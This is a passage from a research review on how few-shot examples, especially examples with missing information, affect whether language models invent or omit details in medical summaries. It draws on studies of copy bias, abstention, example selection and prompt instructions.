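Cleaning an example also differs from adding an absence example. The researchers prompted the model for key events and findings without listing specific items, so nothing in a cleaned example indicates that a follow-up date or a dose was removed. The example no longer shows that additions are allowed, but it doesn't show what to do when requested information is missing. To test that, the researchers would have had to request something specific, such as the date of the next appointment, and include an example whose source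 had no date.

Checking five examples by hand would take only 60 to 90 minutes, based on the 12 to 18 minutes the students needed per text. A single reader will miss some errors, though. In the model-written texts, both students independently marked only 59% of the errors in the final set. GPT-4 was a poor substitute for a human reader. On the doctors' texts, its best prompt found about 21% of the errors, and only 20% of the passages it flagged were actual errors. Newer models may do better.

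### Facts that leak from an example

An accurate example can also cause unsupported content if the model copies details from it, as when the penicillin allergy from the ankle-pain summary appears in the next patient's summary. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) uses the term "copy bias" for this tendency to take words from the examples instead of learning the task. If the example comes from a real patient's record, the copying also puts that patient's medical information into someone else's file.

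The documentation for LangExtract, Google's library for extracting data from text, warns that models may occasionally extract content from the examples instead of the input. The software searches the source text for each extracted item and leaves the item's position blank if it finds no match, so that users can filter those items out. This would catch a penicillin allergy copied from an example if the new record never mentioned penicillin, but it could miss the error if the record mentioned penicillin for another reason, such as a treatment. Summaries are harder to check this way because they reword their source.

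The documentation does not give a rate for how often models copy facts from examples into reports, and no study measuring this was found. The small GPT-3 model that Zhao and colleagues tested repeated one of its example answers in about half of cases, but that model is from 2020 and its answers were only a few words long.

Some much newer models still tend to copy. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built an artificial test in which a nearby example suggests one answer and the rule behind the whole prompt gives another. Of 17 models, about a third preferred the copied answer, a few showed no clear preference, and the rest preferred the rule's answer. The models that followed the rule were also more accurate. The test doesn't involve reports, so it doesn't show how often a leaked allergy would appear in one, but it suggests the risk depends heavily on the model.

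Choosing examples that resemble the new case, as Golchini and colleagues did for emergency notes, might increase the risk, since a detail leaked from an example would look plausible and be harder to spot. Some indirect evidence suggests that similarity also encourages copying. In *Contrast Matters* (2026), models trained with similar examples in their prompts showed more blind copying in a test than models trained with random examples or with a mix designed to provide contrast. The researchers caution that real training data may not show this effect consistently, because not every input has close matches.

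An example can also influence the output without being copied. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) describes "semantic leakage", in which unrelated content in a prompt affects what the model writes. For example, a model might give a person who likes yellow a job driving a school bus. A search for copied words would miss this kind of leak. The researchers found it in every model they tested, and more of it in models trained to follow instructions. They didn't study few-shot examples, but an example is also unrelated to the new patient, so its content could leak in the same way.

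A user can measure how often a model copies details word for word from the examples by including distinctive ones, such as an allergy to a drug that doesn't exist, and searching the outputs for them. Any match must have come from the prompt.

### Showing an error and labelling it as one

Faulty examples that could otherwise mislead a model might become useful if they are labeled as faulty. Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Med-HEAL*, tested this on 962 questions about hospital discharge summaries. They first collected 348 wrong answers from BioMistral-7B, a medical model. In one, the model attributed a patient's thigh fracture to a fall, but the reference answer, taken from the record, was a medication.

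The researchers then tested five models with three kinds of prompt, all using examples from patients with similar records. The first kind included a correct answer. The second included a wrong answer, introduced as "a common mistake to avoid", followed by its correction. The third included both kinds of example. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, as judged by GPT-4o.

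| Prompt | BioMistral | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 53.8 | 76.9 | 89.1 | 88.7 | 92.4 |
| Correct answer | 52.2 | 74.8 | 89.0 | 88.6 | 93.1 |
| Mistake and correction | 49.7 | 75.9 | 89.0 | 86.9 | 92.0 |
| Both | 48.4 | 74.7 | 89.0 | 86.9 | 93.0 |

None of the five models did better with a labelled mistake than with no examples, although most of the losses were small. The labelled mistakes may not have caused all of these losses, since correct answers alone also lowered the scores of BioMistral and DeepSeek. BioMistral has a short context window, and the researchers think long discharge notes left it little room for examples. Only DeepSeek did better with a mistake and its correction than with a correct answer.

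The models did better when they checked their own answers for errors and rewrote any answer in which they found one, with the help of a correct example from a similar case. DeepSeek's accuracy rose to 81.9% and Qwen 2.5's to 92.6%. Liao and colleagues also report results adjusted for GPT-4o's errors as a judge, but these are inconsistent with the unadjusted results. BioMistral loses 3.0 points before the adjustment and gains 2.3 after it, although the adjustment can't turn a loss into a gain. DeepSeek's improvement appears in both sets of results and is large enough to take seriously.

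These results are weak evidence about invention. GPT-4o classified only 5.2% of BioMistral's wrong answers as containing fabricated sources, but found factual errors in 98.0% and incomplete reasoning in 82.2% (an answer could have several labels). Most of the labelled mistakes therefore served as warnings about other kinds of error, and the accuracy score doesn't separate inventions from other errors.

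A labelled mistake about missing information would use the sore-throat record, with "no known allergies" marked as the mistake and "not documented" as the correction. This should help a model that infers rules, because the example explicitly rules out the wrong reading. But if the model mostly repeats what it has just seen, the example puts the invented phrase right after "Allergies:", where it is easiest to copy. An ordinary example with missing information shows the same correct answer without that risk.

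## How do the number and variety of examples change what a model invents?

Adding more examples with no missing information doesn't reliably make a model invent less. The first example often helps a lot, mostly by showing the model what a reply should look like, and later ones add little. The gaps in the examples may matter more than the number of examples. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* tested a small model with one example that left four of its eight categories empty. Across 300 accident reports, the model listed only one item in total for those four categories, while human annotators had found 769.

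### The first example and the ones after it

Studies that vary the number of examples use "hallucination" for different errors. *Med-HALT* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2023) tested models on medical exam questions and on matching research articles to their titles and web links, and counted wrong answers as hallucinations. GPT-3.5 answered 7.31% correctly with no examples. Its accuracy rose with more examples, but the gains shrank after the third.

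The starting point of 7.31% is hard to interpret. When Pal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a sample of questions several times to check its consistency, it got about 28% right each time. The lower figure may partly reflect problems other than invention, such as trouble following the strict reply format. The exam questions also came without a source text, so a wrong answer isn't unsupported content in the sense used here. One of the tests did use fake medical questions that the model was supposed to recognise as fake, but we can't tell from an overall accuracy figure whether more examples helped with those.

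In *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) counted a reply as hallucinated if it failed to address the prompt. When Llama 2 (13B) had to label documents by topic, it gave 102 such replies without an example, about a third of all its replies, and none with one example. In one of the 102, the model asked the user to provide the list of topics. That request isn't an invented fact, and an example easily fixes this kind of error because it shows what the task is.

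Their test on extracting disease names is more relevant. Llama 2 found 449 of 960 disease names with one example, up from 148 with none, but it also listed more wrong ones. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, one example hardly changed the errors. Adding more examples didn't bring steady gains either. Llama 2's score for labelling topics rose from 0.13 with no examples to 0.31 with one, then fell to 0.18 with five.

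*Large Language Models in Summarizing Radiology Report Impressions for Lung Cancer* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested longer text. The models read the findings of Chinese radiology reports and wrote the impression, which gives the radiologist's conclusions. The prompts had zero, one or three randomly chosen example reports, and three clinicians rated the impressions from 1 to 5. The table averages the ratings for the five commercial models (four for PET-CT, because one model couldn't fit an example in its prompt).

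| Rating | Type of scan | No examples | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | CT | 3.96 | 4.13 | 4.15 |
| Correctness | Ultrasound | 3.71 | 3.84 | 4.03 |
| Correctness | PET-CT | 3.48 | 3.51 | 3.50 |
| Conciseness | CT | 2.15 | 3.48 | 3.68 |
| Conciseness | Ultrasound | 2.10 | 3.63 | 3.75 |
| Conciseness | PET-CT | 2.85 | 2.75 | 3.05 |

For CT and ultrasound, the examples mainly made the models' impressions shorter. Correctness improved a little, and three examples clearly beat one only for ultrasound. A shorter impression gives a model fewer chances to invent something, but the researchers didn't count unsupported statements. They judged correctness against the radiologist's own impression, so a claim that matched that impression would score well even if the findings didn't support it.

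Hu and colleagues also discarded incomplete reports before they picked their test cases and examples. This is a sensible way to clean a dataset, but it makes examples with missing information less likely to appear in the prompts. This filtering may be common in other studies too.

Examples made some of the weaker models worse. HuatuoGPT, a small medical model, repeated itself in 3% of its ultrasound impressions with no examples, 28% with one, and 25% with three.

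Very large numbers of examples don't seem to change accuracy much. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o-mini up to 300 examples on six reasoning and question-answering tasks. Its average accuracy was 74.5% with no examples, 76.9% with 100, 77.8% with 200 and 76.9% with 300. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it scored 90.0% with no examples and 88.0% to 88.5% with them, a gap of three or four questions out of 200. None of the study's comparisons between the best and second-best set-ups was statistically significant. The study measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the model invented more or less.

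Too many examples can make a model less accurate. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), accuracy rose at first as the prompt grew, then fell below the level the model reached with no examples. The researchers attribute the drop to long prompts, which impair reasoning, and to distraction, as the model sometimes answered the question in one of the examples instead of the real one. The equivalent error in a medical summary would be to summarise a patient from one of the examples.

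Shukor and colleagues' image models kept getting better at abstaining as the number of examples rose to 32, but the longer prompts also contained more absurd questions. Adding complete examples can't give a model more information about gaps in this way, as the earlier calculation with the two allergy rules showed.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested the general idea behind that calculation. Models had to work out a rule from two, four or eight pairs of inputs and outputs. Prompts drew either on pairs that fitted several rules or on pairs that pointed strongly to one. With the same number of pairs, the models were consistently more accurate when the pairs pointed to one rule, and this advantage generally grew with more pairs. The tasks didn't involve missing information, but the result supports choosing examples that rule out the wrong reading over simply adding more.

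### What happens to a field that the examples leave empty

The aviation study shows this unusually clearly, although its researchers didn't set out to test it. They asked SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, to sort the contents of accident reports into eight categories, such as events, hazards and human factors. If a report had nothing for a category, the correct output was an empty list. The prompts had no examples, one example, four fixed examples, or four chosen for their similarity to the new report. All the examples came from a pool of 12.

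Every example in the pool had at least one empty category, so each was an example of missing information for some categories and of complete information for others. The single example had events, a phase of flight, a hazard and consequences, but its lists of human, technical, environmental and contributing factors were empty.

The table covers three of those four categories. Each cell gives the number of correct items out of all the items the model listed, calculated from the reported precision and recall.

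| Category | Items in the reference | No examples | One example | Four fixed examples | Four similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human factors | 212 | 5 of 65 | none listed | 32 of 188 | 7 of 48 |
| Technical factors | 154 | 3 of 69 | none listed | 1 of 1 | none listed |
| Environmental factors | 394 | 15 of 63 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 28 of 49 |

The model listed 48 environmental factors that the annotators didn't accept when it was given no examples, and none when it was given one. But with one example it also missed 393 of the 394 real factors, a failure that counting only wrong items would hide. It behaved as if it had learned to always leave these categories empty. This is the same mistake as learning to always write "not documented" for allergies, a rule that a single example with missing information can't exclude.

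The columns with four examples fit the output-frequency account. Of the four fixed examples, three had a human factor, one had an environmental factor, and none had a technical factor. With these examples, the model listed 188 human factors, most of them wrong, two environmental factors, and one technical factor. When the researchers selected examples by similarity instead, 296 of the 300 prompts had at least one example with an environmental factor, and the model listed 49 environmental factors.

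The single example may also have influenced how much the model wrote in the other categories. The example had four consequences, about twice the average for a report. The model listed 652 consequences, of which only 247 were correct, while the annotators had found 560.

The researchers warn that they didn't vary category coverage independently, so other differences between the examples could explain the pattern. With no examples, the software could read only 71 of the model's 300 outputs, so the counts in that column would probably have been higher if the model had kept to the format. An item the annotators didn't accept could also be a real detail placed in the wrong category. SmolLM2 is very small, and a stronger model might work out when a category should be empty.

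The model also had to link items, for example by stating that one contributed to another. Going from one example to four fixed examples increased the number of wrong links from 255 to 712, but the number of right links only from 26 to 31. Not all of the wrong links were inventions, since about 41% of the links across all the prompts were malformed, often because the model had misspelled the label.

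The researchers repeated the test with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, on 35 of the reports. Qwen3-8B did best with one example, both at finding items and at linking them. SmolLM2, tested on all 300 reports, had done best with one example at linking items but not at finding them.

### Choosing examples for each new input

Software that selects examples by similarity usually turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. It then compares the new input with every example in a pool and puts the closest few in the prompt.

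Choosing examples similar to the new input can help when they are likely to need the same answer as the input. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to label articles about COVID-19 by topic. It scored 0.59 with one fixed example, 0.65 with the most similar example and 0.71 with the five most similar. But when extracting the names of diseases and chemicals, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse with one similar example than with one fixed example. In the aviation study, the score for finding items was 32.3% with four similar examples and 31.5% with four fixed ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

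Krazius and colleagues found that five similar examples did about as well on average as hundreds of fixed ones. A user who chooses examples well can therefore keep the prompt short and avoid some of the problems of long prompts.

Similarity is a weak way to find absence examples, because a record's embedding mostly reflects the information the record contains. For the woman with a cough and type 2 diabetes, the closest records would be about coughs, chest infections and diabetes. Her missing allergy entry adds no words for the software to match. Unless missing allergy entries tend to go with certain illnesses, whether any of the closest records also lacks one is largely down to chance.

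In the aviation study, only one of the 12 examples had any technical factors. Selecting examples by similarity put it in 26 of the 300 prompts, while drawing four at random would have put it in about 100. The rare example here had the information, but software that ignores which fields are filled could just as easily pass over a rare example that lacks it.

Random selection isn't reliable either. If 10% of the records in a large pool lack an allergy entry, the chance that *k* randomly drawn examples include none of them is 0.9 to the power *k*.

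| Examples drawn | Chance of no absence example |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |

If 10% of records lack a field, a user would need 29 random examples to bring the chance that none of them shows the gap below 5%. Covering several fields is harder. If allergies and medication are each missing from 10% of records, independently of each other, five random examples will include both gaps only about 17% of the time. Many few-shot prompts in published studies may therefore contain no absence example for the field in question, so we can't learn from their results how such an example would affect the model.

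Another approach is to select for diversity. The software can take the most similar example first, then favor ones that differ from those already chosen. This avoids filling the prompt with near-copies, and in training experiments a mix designed for contrast reduced blind copying. But if the software measures difference with the same embeddings, it will mostly vary the subject matter. It could choose records about five different illnesses that all list an allergy, so no example would show what to do when the allergy is missing.

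A more direct method would be to sort the pool by whether each record has an allergy entry, then take the most similar record from each group. The woman with a cough would get two examples about similar illnesses, one with an allergy and one marked "not documented". This comes close to showing the same record with and without the allergy sentence. The aviation researchers recommend a similar method, selecting examples for coverage of the categories as well as for similarity, but they haven't tested it.

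### How many absence examples, and where to put them

In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, Sinha and McDonald (2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicians had written 614 questions about radiology reports without seeing the text, and 154 of the questions had no answer in the reports. The models had to copy out the answer or mark the question as unanswerable.

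The researchers added examples one at a time. The first two had answers, and the third, placed last, didn't. The false-answer rate is the share of unanswerable questions that a model answered, and the over-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions that it declined.

| Examples in the prompt | Average false-answer rate | Average over-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 11.7% |
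| One answerable | 18.3% | 10.8% |
| Two answerable | 17.1% | 10.5% |
| Two answerable, then one unanswerable | 14.3% | 14.2% |

The two answerable examples made almost no difference to the average false-answer rate. The unanswerable example lowered it by 2.8 percentage points but raised over-abstention by 3.7. Across all the models, it removed 73 false answers and introduced 18 new ones. It also removed 272 answers to answerable questions, about three-quarters of which overlapped substantially with the correct answer.

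Most of the benefit came from one model, Llama 4 Scout, which accounted for 34 of the net 55 false answers avoided. Its false-answer rate rose from 26% to 40% with a single answerable example, then fell to 12% with the unanswerable example. The combined rate for the other 12 models fell by only about one percentage point.

The instructions already told the models to mark questions with no answer, which may be why the example added so little. Slobodkin and colleagues saw the same with their Flan models.

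Sinha and McDonald note that they can't separate the effect of an unanswerable example from the effect of adding a third example. Testing a prompt with three answerable examples would have let them do so. They also used only one unanswerable example, and a different one might have worked better or worse. Slobodkin and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over three sets of examples.

*Query Carefully* (2025) comes closer to testing the share of absence examples. Its models turned questions into database queries, and some of the questions had no answer in the database. The researchers varied how many answerable and how many unanswerable examples the prompt included. With written rules about unanswerable questions but no examples, accuracy was 0.37. Answerable examples raised it, and more unanswerable examples raised it further. The best prompts had both kinds and came close to 0.8.

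When every question in the test had an answer, adding unanswerable examples to the answerable ones left accuracy at about 0.6. So these examples didn't noticeably make the model abstain too often, unlike the example in the radiology experiment. The difference may come from the balance of answerable and unanswerable examples, or from the task, since a database has a fixed list of tables and columns that a model can check a question against.

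In the biomedical extraction test with GPT-3 described earlier, adding a second absence example greatly increased empty answers, whether or not the sentence named a disease. The best share of absence examples therefore probably depends on how well a model already detects missing information. For a model that does this well, one absence example may be enough to show it what to write.

Training experiments give some indirect support to the idea that a few absence examples can be enough. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) fine-tuned a model that searches for answers, using data in which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of cases ended in a refusal. The trained models refused 0%, 10.9%, 13.1% and 10.7% of questions, respectively, so nearly all of the change came with the first 10%. Accuracy on attempted questions also rose, from 53.0% with no refusals in the data to 59.3% with 10%, and was slightly lower at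 30% than at 10%.

*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) trains a model on just one unanswerable question. The model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has been given a two-sentence instruction to abstain. After training, it also abstained on other unanswerable problems without the instruction. The researchers conclude that the model already had the ability to abstain and that training only brought it out. Both results come from training, so neither shows what the same examples would do in a prompt.

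We found no experiment that varied only the position of an example with missing information. The recency bias that Zhao and colleagues measured in GPT-3 suggests that such an example would have the strongest effect in last place, where Sinha and McDonald put theirs. The model might then invent less, omit more, or both. If a complete example came last instead, the model might be more likely to copy the allergy listed in it.

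The effect of the absence example's position would be easy to test. With one absence example among four, a researcher could try all four positions on the same records. If the results differed a lot, a user could not safely assume that a finding from one order applies to a prompt with another.

### What kind of gap the example shows

An example with missing information can be too easy, as Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024) showed with fine-tuning in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*. They trained T5-XL, an older language model, on questions paired with either suitable passages or randomly chosen ones, for which the correct reply was "unanswerable". Then they tested it on passages that were related to the question but didn't answer it.

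For the question of who plays King Joffrey in *Game of Thrones*, one such passage praised the actor's performance without naming him. Another named the actor, Jack Gleeson, but described him walking through Dublin and painting. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

| Unanswerable cases in the training data | Random passage | Passage about the question | Passage that mentions the answer |
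|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages only | 98.0% | 1.1% | 68.1% |
| Random passages and SQuAD 2.0 questions | 98.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The model trained only on random passages had apparently learned to check whether the passage was on the right subject, which works well for random passages but fails almost completely for related ones. Adding the unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, which are about the same subject as their paragraphs, fixed the problem.

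A prompt could mislead a model in the same way. If the source in an absence example is a blank page or an unrelated letter, the model could learn to write "not documented" only when there is no proper medical record. The example should use a normal record that happens to lack an allergy entry, like the record of the woman with a cough. A harder example would use a record that mentions penicillin as a past treatment without mentioning allergies. Like the passage about Jack Gleeson, that record would contain a tempting answer but not support it.

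Related passages still lead more recent systems to answer when they should refuse, though much less often. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) tested four models on legal questions with passages that didn't contain enough information to answer them. They correctly refused 95.0% of the time when the passages were random. When a search method had picked passages that looked relevant, they refused 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the method.

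The unanswerable example in Sinha and McDonald's prompt was a near miss of this sort. Its question was about gallbladder stones, and the report described a stone in the bile duct of a patient whose gallbladder had been removed. The accompanying explanation was only that the information wasn't mentioned, with no reason why the bile duct stone was the wrong answer. A model might therefore have learned to abstain whenever an answer looked slightly doubtful, which could account for some of the good answers the models withdrew.

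The missing item should probably vary too, or the model may learn to mark gaps in only one field. SmolLM2 seems to have tied emptiness to particular categories in this way. Two examples with different gaps would work against that, especially if each fills the field that the other leaves empty. In the medical case, one record would list an allergy but no medication, and the other would list a medication but no allergy. Together they would show each field both filled and empty, so the prompt would need no extra examples.

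Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement on written reports. Sinha and McDonald propose a similar experiment on question answering. They would compare a prompt that has several unanswerable examples, ranging from plain gaps to near misses and each with its own explanation, with a prompt that has the same number of answerable examples.

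## Is a written instruction as good as an example, and does either make models leave out too much?

An instruction is usually at least as good as an example at getting a model to abstain when information is missing. Slobodkin and colleagues found that an instruction beat an example with missing information in all nine of their comparisons. An example is better for showing exactly what the output should look like. Either can make a model leave out information that the source contains. With examples, this risk seems greatest when the prompt shows the blank but not the reason for it.

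### What each prompt can convey

Take the record of the woman with a cough, which has no allergy entry. A user could try three prompts:

- the instruction "State only what the record contains"
- an absence example, the woman with a sore throat, whose summary has "Allergies: not documented"
- both

The instruction covers the whole summary, so a model that follows it won't invent a medication or a follow-up date either. But it doesn't specify what to write when information is missing. "Not documented", "unknown" and no allergy line at all would each comply. A model might also write "no known allergies" because the record lists none. The user could specify "not documented" for missing allergies, but would then need a similar instruction for every field that might be empty.

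The example with missing information shows the model how to word the gap and where to end the line. Wen and colleagues describe partial abstention, in which a reply both declines and answers, such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...". In a medical summary, this would be "Allergies: not documented, probably none". The line in the example ends at "not documented". The example also shows that the rest of the summary should be complete despite the gap.

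The example is weak because it gives no reason for the blank. With the made-up numbers used earlier, a model given only this example assigns a 16% probability to the wrong rule, "always write 'not documented' for allergies". Adding an instruction should lower that probability. If a user who wants only supported content is 20 times as likely to write "State only what the record contains" as a user who wants the allergy line always blank, the probability falls to about 1%. In theory, then, the instruction has much the same effect as a complete example.

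Real models don't seem to combine an instruction and an example this neatly. Sinha and McDonald added their example of an unanswerable question to a prompt that already had an instruction. The example still made 12 of the 13 models decline more answerable questions, while only 7 gave fewer false answers.

Examples don't reliably convey form either. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tested 20 models on very simple instructions and found that giving them three examples increased the share of acceptable outputs for only 12.

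### How well an instruction works alone

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested an instruction to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. The main test had 50 hand-written questions, ten of each of these kinds:

- The passage contains the answer.
- The passage is empty or lacks the answer.
- Two sources contradict each other.
- The passage is on the right topic but lacks the answer.
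- The question is unanswerable, and the prompt demands a confident answer.

The model was supposed to answer the first 10 and abstain on the other 40. A separate test used 100 TruthfulQA questions with no passage, and only abstaining counted as correct.

| Model | Hallucination, no instruction | Hallucination, with instruction | Needless abstentions, with instruction | No-passage questions answered, with instruction |
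|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 1 of 10 | 0 of 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 1 of 10 | 0 of 100 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 0 of 10 | 38 of 100 |

The study's 10% rate of needless abstention is one question in ten for each model, which gives a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 45%. Even with perfect scores on the 40 questions that called for abstention, the true hallucination rate could be as high as 9%. GPT-3.5-turbo's 6% is three of the 50 questions. The totals imply that one of these was a wrong answer to an answerable question, so the model failed to abstain on only two of the 40.

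Most of the improvement came from questions unlike a missing allergy entry. Without the instruction, GPT-4o-mini answered all ten questions with contradictory sources, five of the ten with a demand for confidence, and three of the ten with a related passage. Subtracting these from its total leaves only one hallucination on the ten questions where the answer was just missing, so the instruction could improve little there.

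The no-passage test is larger, but its scoring favoured the instruction because a reply counted as an abstention only if it began with "abstain". None of the models' replies did so without the instruction, perhaps only because nobody had asked them to use the word. GPT-3.5-turbo's 38 answers are more informative because the model had received the instruction and still didn't follow it.

Hintsanen also tried a software gate that blocked an answer when repeated attempts disagreed, when rewording the question changed the answer, or when few of the answer's words came from the passage. The gate alone caused no needless abstentions, but the models still hallucinated on 18% to 24% of questions. Combining the gate with the instruction lowered the hallucination rate to 0% to 4%, but the needless abstentions returned.

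All three models were already dated in 2026. Hintsanen didn't test examples and used only one wording of the instruction, so the study can't show whether an example would have done better.

*AbstentionOPSD* mainly studies training, but it also includes a larger test of how models without that training respond to an instruction. The two-sentence instruction told them to answer if the given information was enough and to abstain if it wasn't. The test had 744 problems in mathematics, history and science, many of which lacked a necessary fact.

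| Model | Unanswerable problems handled correctly, no instruction | With instruction | Needless abstention, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.5% | 69.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.0% | 74.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8% | 78.7% | 0.0% |

The instruction greatly improved abstention and barely reduced accuracy on answerable problems. The models that Kim and colleagues tested lost far more correct answers when told to abstain. The wording could explain part of the difference, because the *AbstentionOPSD* instruction covers both answerable and unanswerable problems. But the Qwen3 models also reason before they answer, and the two studies used different tasks. Neither study compared an instruction that covers both kinds of problem with an instruction that covers only one.

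A two-sided instruction for the allergy line might be "Report every allergy in the record. If the record doesn't mention allergies, write 'not documented'." This adds one sentence to the prompt and addresses the risk that the model will omit real allergies.

### When a model copies the blank

A model can learn from an example with missing information that outputs are often blank, without learning when to leave them blank. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, compared four prompts on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. The model had to use a passage to answer time-related questions, such as who someone's spouse was in certain years. All four prompts included an instruction to reply "No Answer" if there was no correct answer. One had only that instruction, and the others added an answerable example, an unanswerable example, or both.

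With only the unanswerable example, the model generally abstained more often on both answerable and unanswerable questions. Zhou and colleagues call this "over-prudent". With both examples, it behaved almost the same as with only the answerable one. Adding the answerable example seems to have removed the extra caution, including the extra correct abstentions.

This may be because the examples gave a question and an answer but left out the passage. The unanswerable one asked where Josep Rull, a Catalan politician, was detained from June 2019 to June 2020, and nothing in it shows why the answer is "No Answer". A model could learn from it that "No Answer" is a common reply, but not what makes a question unanswerable.

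In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used examples in which the question had even less to do with whether the answer was left blank. Each prompt had ten example questions, of which none, one, four or six had the answer "UNANSWERED". When asked what year Baleka Mbete became deputy president of South Africa, the example answer was "UNANSWERED" in the most cautious prompt and 2008 in a prompt that required an answer every time.

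The researchers tested whether the models became better at choosing which questions to refuse, or just refused more. They made each model answer the questions it had refused, to see which it would have got wrong. From this they calculated a refusal index, which is high when a model mostly refuses questions it would get wrong.

Across five models, switching from the least to the most cautious prompt changed the averages as follows. Each change is a percentage of the model's mean score across the prompts.

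| Measure | Average change |
|---|---|
| Share of questions refused | +98% |
| Share of all questions answered correctly | −80% |
| Share of attempted questions answered correctly | +49% |
| Refusal index | +7% |

The models refused far more but were hardly better at choosing what to refuse, which is what we would expect if the examples mainly changed how often they refused. Gemma 3 12B was an exception, with an index that rose by 42%. The more cautious prompts also had more cautious instructions, so the study can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the instructions. The questions tested what the models remembered, without a source to check, so the result is only indirect evidence about records and reports.

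Pushing a model towards abstaining in general can make it abstain where there is no reason to. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that changed models' internal activity in a direction associated with abstaining on test questions. The models then also abstained on 64% to 90% of ordinary conversational openers, up from 8% to 14%. One replied to "Hey man, what's up?" by stating that there was no prior conversation or context. Prompts may not have such a strong effect.

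In an extreme case of excessive abstention, Zhou and colleagues trained a model by rewarding correct answers and correct abstentions, using data in which half the questions were unanswerable. The model then abstained on all 2,866 test questions, though only 322 had no answer.

### Pairing an absence example with a complete one

The obvious remedy for over-omission is the matched pair suggested earlier, the same record with and without its allergy sentence, but none of the experiments above tested it. Zhou and colleagues used both kinds of example, but the examples were about different people and had no passages. Sinha and McDonald included the reports, but their two answerable examples and one unanswerable example came from different reports. Their result shows that complete examples in the prompt aren't enough to prevent over-omission. The best prompts in *Query Carefully* had both kinds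 of example, but the task was writing database queries.

The strongest evidence for matched pairs comes from training. *AbstentionOPSD* trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on a single problem about the cost of a payphone call. The problem gave the rate after the sixteenth minute but not the initial rate. The paper trained another copy on the same problem with the initial rate restored.

| Training problem | Unanswerable problems handled correctly | Needless abstention |
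|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Initial rate missing | 86.1% | 3.2% |
| Initial rate given | 45.8% | 0.0% |

The two versions differed by one sentence, but the incomplete one produced a large gain and the complete one produced none, so the model was responding to the missing information and not to payphones or arithmetic. The researchers didn't train a model on both versions together, so we don't know whether adding the complete version would have prevented the needless abstentions.

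### Checking for over-omission with paired records

A user can test a prompt the same way, by taking records that list an allergy, removing the allergy from a copy of each, and running the prompt on both versions. The test records should not appear in the prompt as examples.

| Summary when the record lists penicillin | Summary when the entry is removed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | Not documented | Followed the record both times |
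| Penicillin | Penicillin, or no known allergies | Invented an allergy status |
| Not documented | Not documented | Left the line blank regardless of the record |
| Not documented | Penicillin, or no known allergies | Made both errors |

A third version of each record, containing the words "no known drug allergies", would show whether the model still reports a negative finding when the record supports it.

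A test with few pairs cannot rule out a high omission rate. If a model reports the allergy in all 100 records that list one, the 95% confidence interval for its omission rate reaches almost 4%. With ten records, as in Hintsanen's answerable set, it would reach about 31%.

A prompt can lower the invention rate just by making the model answer less, which can make a comparison between two prompts misleading. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues that a fair comparison has to hold the answer rate fixed. A user can't set that rate directly in a prompt, but can try several wordings and compare those with similar omission rates.

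An example that makes a model more discerning should mostly remove bad answers. Sinha and McDonald scored the answers that their models withdrew after seeing the unanswerable example. These had averaged 0.70 for overlap with the correct answer, compared with 0.75 for the answers the models kept. The difference was small enough to be chance, so it is not clear evidence that the models withdrew their weaker answers.

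### What a missed allergy costs against an invented one

Missing a penicillin allergy could lead to a dangerous prescription, while inventing one could keep a patient from the best antibiotic. An invented "no known allergies" may be as dangerous as a missed allergy, because a doctor could take it as clearance to prescribe.

The harm from an omission depends on what the reader sees. "Not documented" is wrong if the record lists an allergy, but it gives the reader a reason to check, which a missing line does not. Sinha and McDonald point out that over-abstention sends the clinician back to the full report. That helps only if someone goes back, and nobody might if the system passes the summary straight to other software.

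We can work out when an absence example is worth adding. It prevents some inventions in records that lack the item and causes some omissions in records that have it. The example pays off if an invention is worse than an omission by more than this factor:

(share of records with the item ÷ share without it) × (rise in omission rate ÷ fall in invention rate)

In Sinha and McDonald's test, the unanswerable example raised the omission rate by 3.7 percentage points and lowered the invention rate by 2.8. The table applies those averages to different sets of records.

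| Records that lack the item | How many times worse an invention must be |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 10% | 12 |
| 5% | 25 |

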